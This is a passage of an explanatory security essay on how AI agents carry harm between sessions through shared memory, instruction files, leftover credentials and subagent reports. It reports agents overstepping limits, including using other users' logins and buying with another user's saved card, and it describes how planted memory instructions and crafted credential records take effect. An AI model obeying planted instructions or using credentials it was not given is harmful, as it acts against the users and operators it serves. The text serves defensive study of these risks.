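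Opus 4.7 refused to expose the private key in every session, but the rule was still in the file at the end of every sequence. When it found the credit card rule, it usually warned the user and suggested deleting it. This is sensible, since an agent that deletes its owner's instructions without asking would cause other problems. But if the user ignores the warning, a weaker model can still follow the rule in a later session. The Codex models more often removed the private key rule themselves.

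These results assume that a bad rule is already in the agents' instruction files. Gadgil and colleagues also tried to get the agents to write outside content into those files themselves, but didn't easily succeed. A user could still import a bad rule by copying someone else's configuration, now a common practice.

Xu and colleagues tested both stages on Nanobot, an open-source assistant. An outsider sent the agent a message meant to make it save a harmful instruction, either in its memory or in a list of scheduled tasks. The researchers then started five fresh sessions, one after another, with no further involvement from the outsider, and checked whether the agent acted on the instruction. The table gives the memory results as a share of all 36 tests.

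| Model | Saved the instruction | Acted on it in the first later session | Acted on it in the fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.2% | 30.6% | 36.1% |
| GLM-5 | 25.0% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 66.7% | 44.4% | 41.7% |

An instruction that got into memory stayed effective because the file didn't change between sessions. The 8.3% for GPT-5.4, though, amounts to only three tests. Every later session also made the same request, which was chosen to be relevant to the planted instruction, so real users would probably trigger that instruction less often.

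Nanobot's design also matters, because it puts the memory file into the model's instructions and tells the model to apply saved preferences without asking for confirmation. An agent that obeys a planted note is therefore partly following its instructions. When the researchers repeated the memory tests on another program, Hermes, the success rate of attacks fell from 52.8% to 27.8% on Qwen3 and from 22.2% to 5.6% on Claude. Hermes's scanner for malicious memories recognised none of the 89 files that contained one. The researchers attribute the drop to the models, which refused more often when they had Hermes's larger set of tools.

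They also tried labelling saved files as untrusted. With Claude, this cut successful attacks through memory and scheduled tasks from 16.7% to 3.0%, almost entirely because the agent saved fewer of the attacker's instructions. The label made little difference once an instruction was already in a file. *AgentCanary* (2026) likewise found that instructions placed in memory beforehand worked against most models, with Claude Opus 4.6 a clear exception.

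An agent is in one way easier to attack through leftovers from an earlier task than a CI job is, because plain text may be enough and the attacker needs no flaw in any program. But an agent may recognise a bad instruction and refuse it, whereas a job runs an altered build tool every time. An operator can't count on that refusal, because it varies so much with the model and with how ordinary the instruction looks.

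### Credentials an agent uses without an attacker

A CI attack requires someone to steal or misuse a credential, but an agent may use another person's credential simply because it is there. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) studied this in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users. One shared memory held 763 of the users' past logins, and a search selected five notes from it for each task.

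The search returned another user's login for 84.7% of the apps that tasks required, but the agents rarely used one. DeepSeek never did in the 60 runs where the notes described earlier sessions, and did in three of the 60 where the notes read like facts about the current user. Counting every exposed credential as a security failure would therefore greatly exaggerate the harm in this setting.

The researchers then replaced the current user's login for one app with another user's, worded as if it were the current user's own record. Each of the seven models now used the wrong account in 28 to 33 of 35 runs, and changed something in it in 4 to 15 runs. In one run with a slightly different record, the agent bought earbuds with another user's saved card and passed all nine official checks for the task.

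The test was deliberately difficult. According to the record, the agent could use the logins directly, and only the mismatched username suggested a problem. When the researchers put the user's own login back beside the wrong one, misuse fell from 31 of 35 runs to one for DeepSeek and to none for Claude Sonnet 5. The risk is greatest when an agent needs a credential, lacks the right one and finds exactly one that seems to fit. This could easily happen in a reused workspace, for example if an earlier task left a login behind and nobody set one up for the next.

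Across the runs that allowed a direct comparison, naming the owner in each note reduced misuse from 92 of 305 to one. A general instruction to use only the requester's credentials helped much less. But the agent relied on whatever name it saw, so much of the misuse returned when the note named the wrong owner. For this reason, So and colleagues treat the names as an addition to access control. The system should take the name from the login that started the session, since a leftover note may be wrong.

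### Memory that destroying the machine doesn't remove

A company can give every session a new container and still connect them all to one memory service. Destroying the containers then leaves the memory intact, much as destroying a CI runner leaves a poisoned shared cache intact.

Trimming the memory isn't a reliable substitute for deleting it. *Zombie Agents* (2026) tested planted instructions against common ways of managing long memories, including summarising them and discarding older parts, and found that neither dependably removed the instructions. An agent might copy an instruction into a summary, where it is harder to trace to its source than in the original note.

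Agents in separate sandboxes may still be able to share information. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated during a security incident in July 2026.

An operator has to keep low-trust and privileged tasks separate in memory as well as on machines. Memory from a low-trust task shouldn't load automatically in a privileged one, even if the two tasks run on different machines.

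### One user's successive tasks

If one person asks an agent to fix three bugs in the same project, a shared workspace is usually fine. The tasks have the same permissions, so sharing gives none of them extra authority, and it saves time.

The argument applies once one of those tasks reads a stranger's material and a later one can take more actions. *MemHarmBench* (2026), a set of tests for harm that passes between sessions, gives an example that involves no code. The user imports a note containing an instruction to name a certain company in future expense summaries. In a later session, the agent names that company instead of the intended recipient but otherwise writes the summary correctly, so the user may not notice.

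For this user, it is best to separate tasks by kind. They could keep one workspace for everyday development and start a new one, without the old memory, for releases and payments. Separating every task would take more effort and add little protection.

Separating tasks by authority doesn't solve every problem with saved state. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) found that ordinary conversations can leave an agent with risky habits without any attacker, including in tests that started from real users' conversations. If a user approves a shortcut once and the agent saves it as a general preference, the user's next task may go wrong even though it has the same permissions. The user needs a way to review what the agent has saved.

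### A shared team agent

An agent that serves a whole team fits the argument best, because its users often have different permissions, as in the earlier example of the salary file and the contractor.

Restricting memories to their owner is a well-understood partial remedy. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Mudgal and colleagues in which one user's memories reached another through a shared store. Dividing or filtering the store by owner, or checking ownership before the agent saw the results, could block the leak. However, the experiment used invented users, and a company would also have to separate files and processes on shared machines.

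Permissions don't prevent every failure, however. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied harmless requests that caused errors for other people. In its example, one user of a hospital database tells the agent that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent saves this definition. When another user asks about last year, meaning the calendar year, the agent gives the wrong number without warning.

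The team wrote 34 such conventions for two medical databases and a simulated Slack workspace. It paired each one with up to three later tasks that the agent, running on GPT-4o, could do correctly without it. The convention changed the result in 59.6% of runs on one database, 70.7% on the other, and 57.4% on Slack. These rates are weak evidence of how often this happens in practice, because the researchers chose conventions that would cause errors if reused and GPT-4o is now an old model.

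Removing personal conventions before saving a conversation cut the Slack rate to 6%. On the databases it fell only to 41% and 33%, because the cleaning changed only the text, and the agent copied the conventions from code saved with earlier answers. On the second database, nearly all the failures before cleaning were wrong answers that gave no sign of a problem.

Leakage could occur between two users with identical permissions, so separating memory by permission level wouldn't prevent it. But separating all memory by user would defeat much of the purpose of a team agent. A reasonable compromise is to keep each person's memories separate by default and have someone approve what becomes shared, such as a definition the whole team has agreed on. Login details and copied code should stay out of shared memory unless there is a strong reason to include them.

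### A parent agent and its subagent

A parent agent might have a subagent research a library, then continue working in the same workspace. The subagent has been reading web pages, while the parent often has more authority because it may hold the user's credentials and the full conversation.

There is less direct evidence here. The closest is a 2026 study, described in the survey on memory security, in which researchers gave agents harmful goals through their instructions. The agents could save those goals for a later agent to pursue, even one running on a different model. When the researchers turned off the memory feature, some agents passed the goals on through shared files instead. This shows that a goal can pass from one agent to another through a workspace, though the researchers supplied the goal and the study wasn't about subagents.

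Some of what passes from a subagent to its parent agent is legitimate, because the parent asked for it. The same is true in CI when one job builds a program and another tests it. But a parent that asks for a report on a library doesn't have to accept the subagent's background processes, saved logins and changes to settings. It can copy the report into its own workspace and let the operator discard the rest. If the subagent spent an hour compiling software, repeating that work in a clean workspace may be slow, but it's safer if the parent is about to publish the result.

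Even if only the report is moved, it may contain an instruction that the subagent copied from a website, and the parent has to read the report to use it. CI projects can often avoid this problem. The Firebase workflow needed a pull request number, so a simple check for digits would have stopped the attack. There is no equivalent check for a page of prose. A fresh workspace protects the parent only from what the subagent left on the machine, so the operator also has to limit what the parent can do after reading the report, for instance by requiring a person's approval before it publishes anything.
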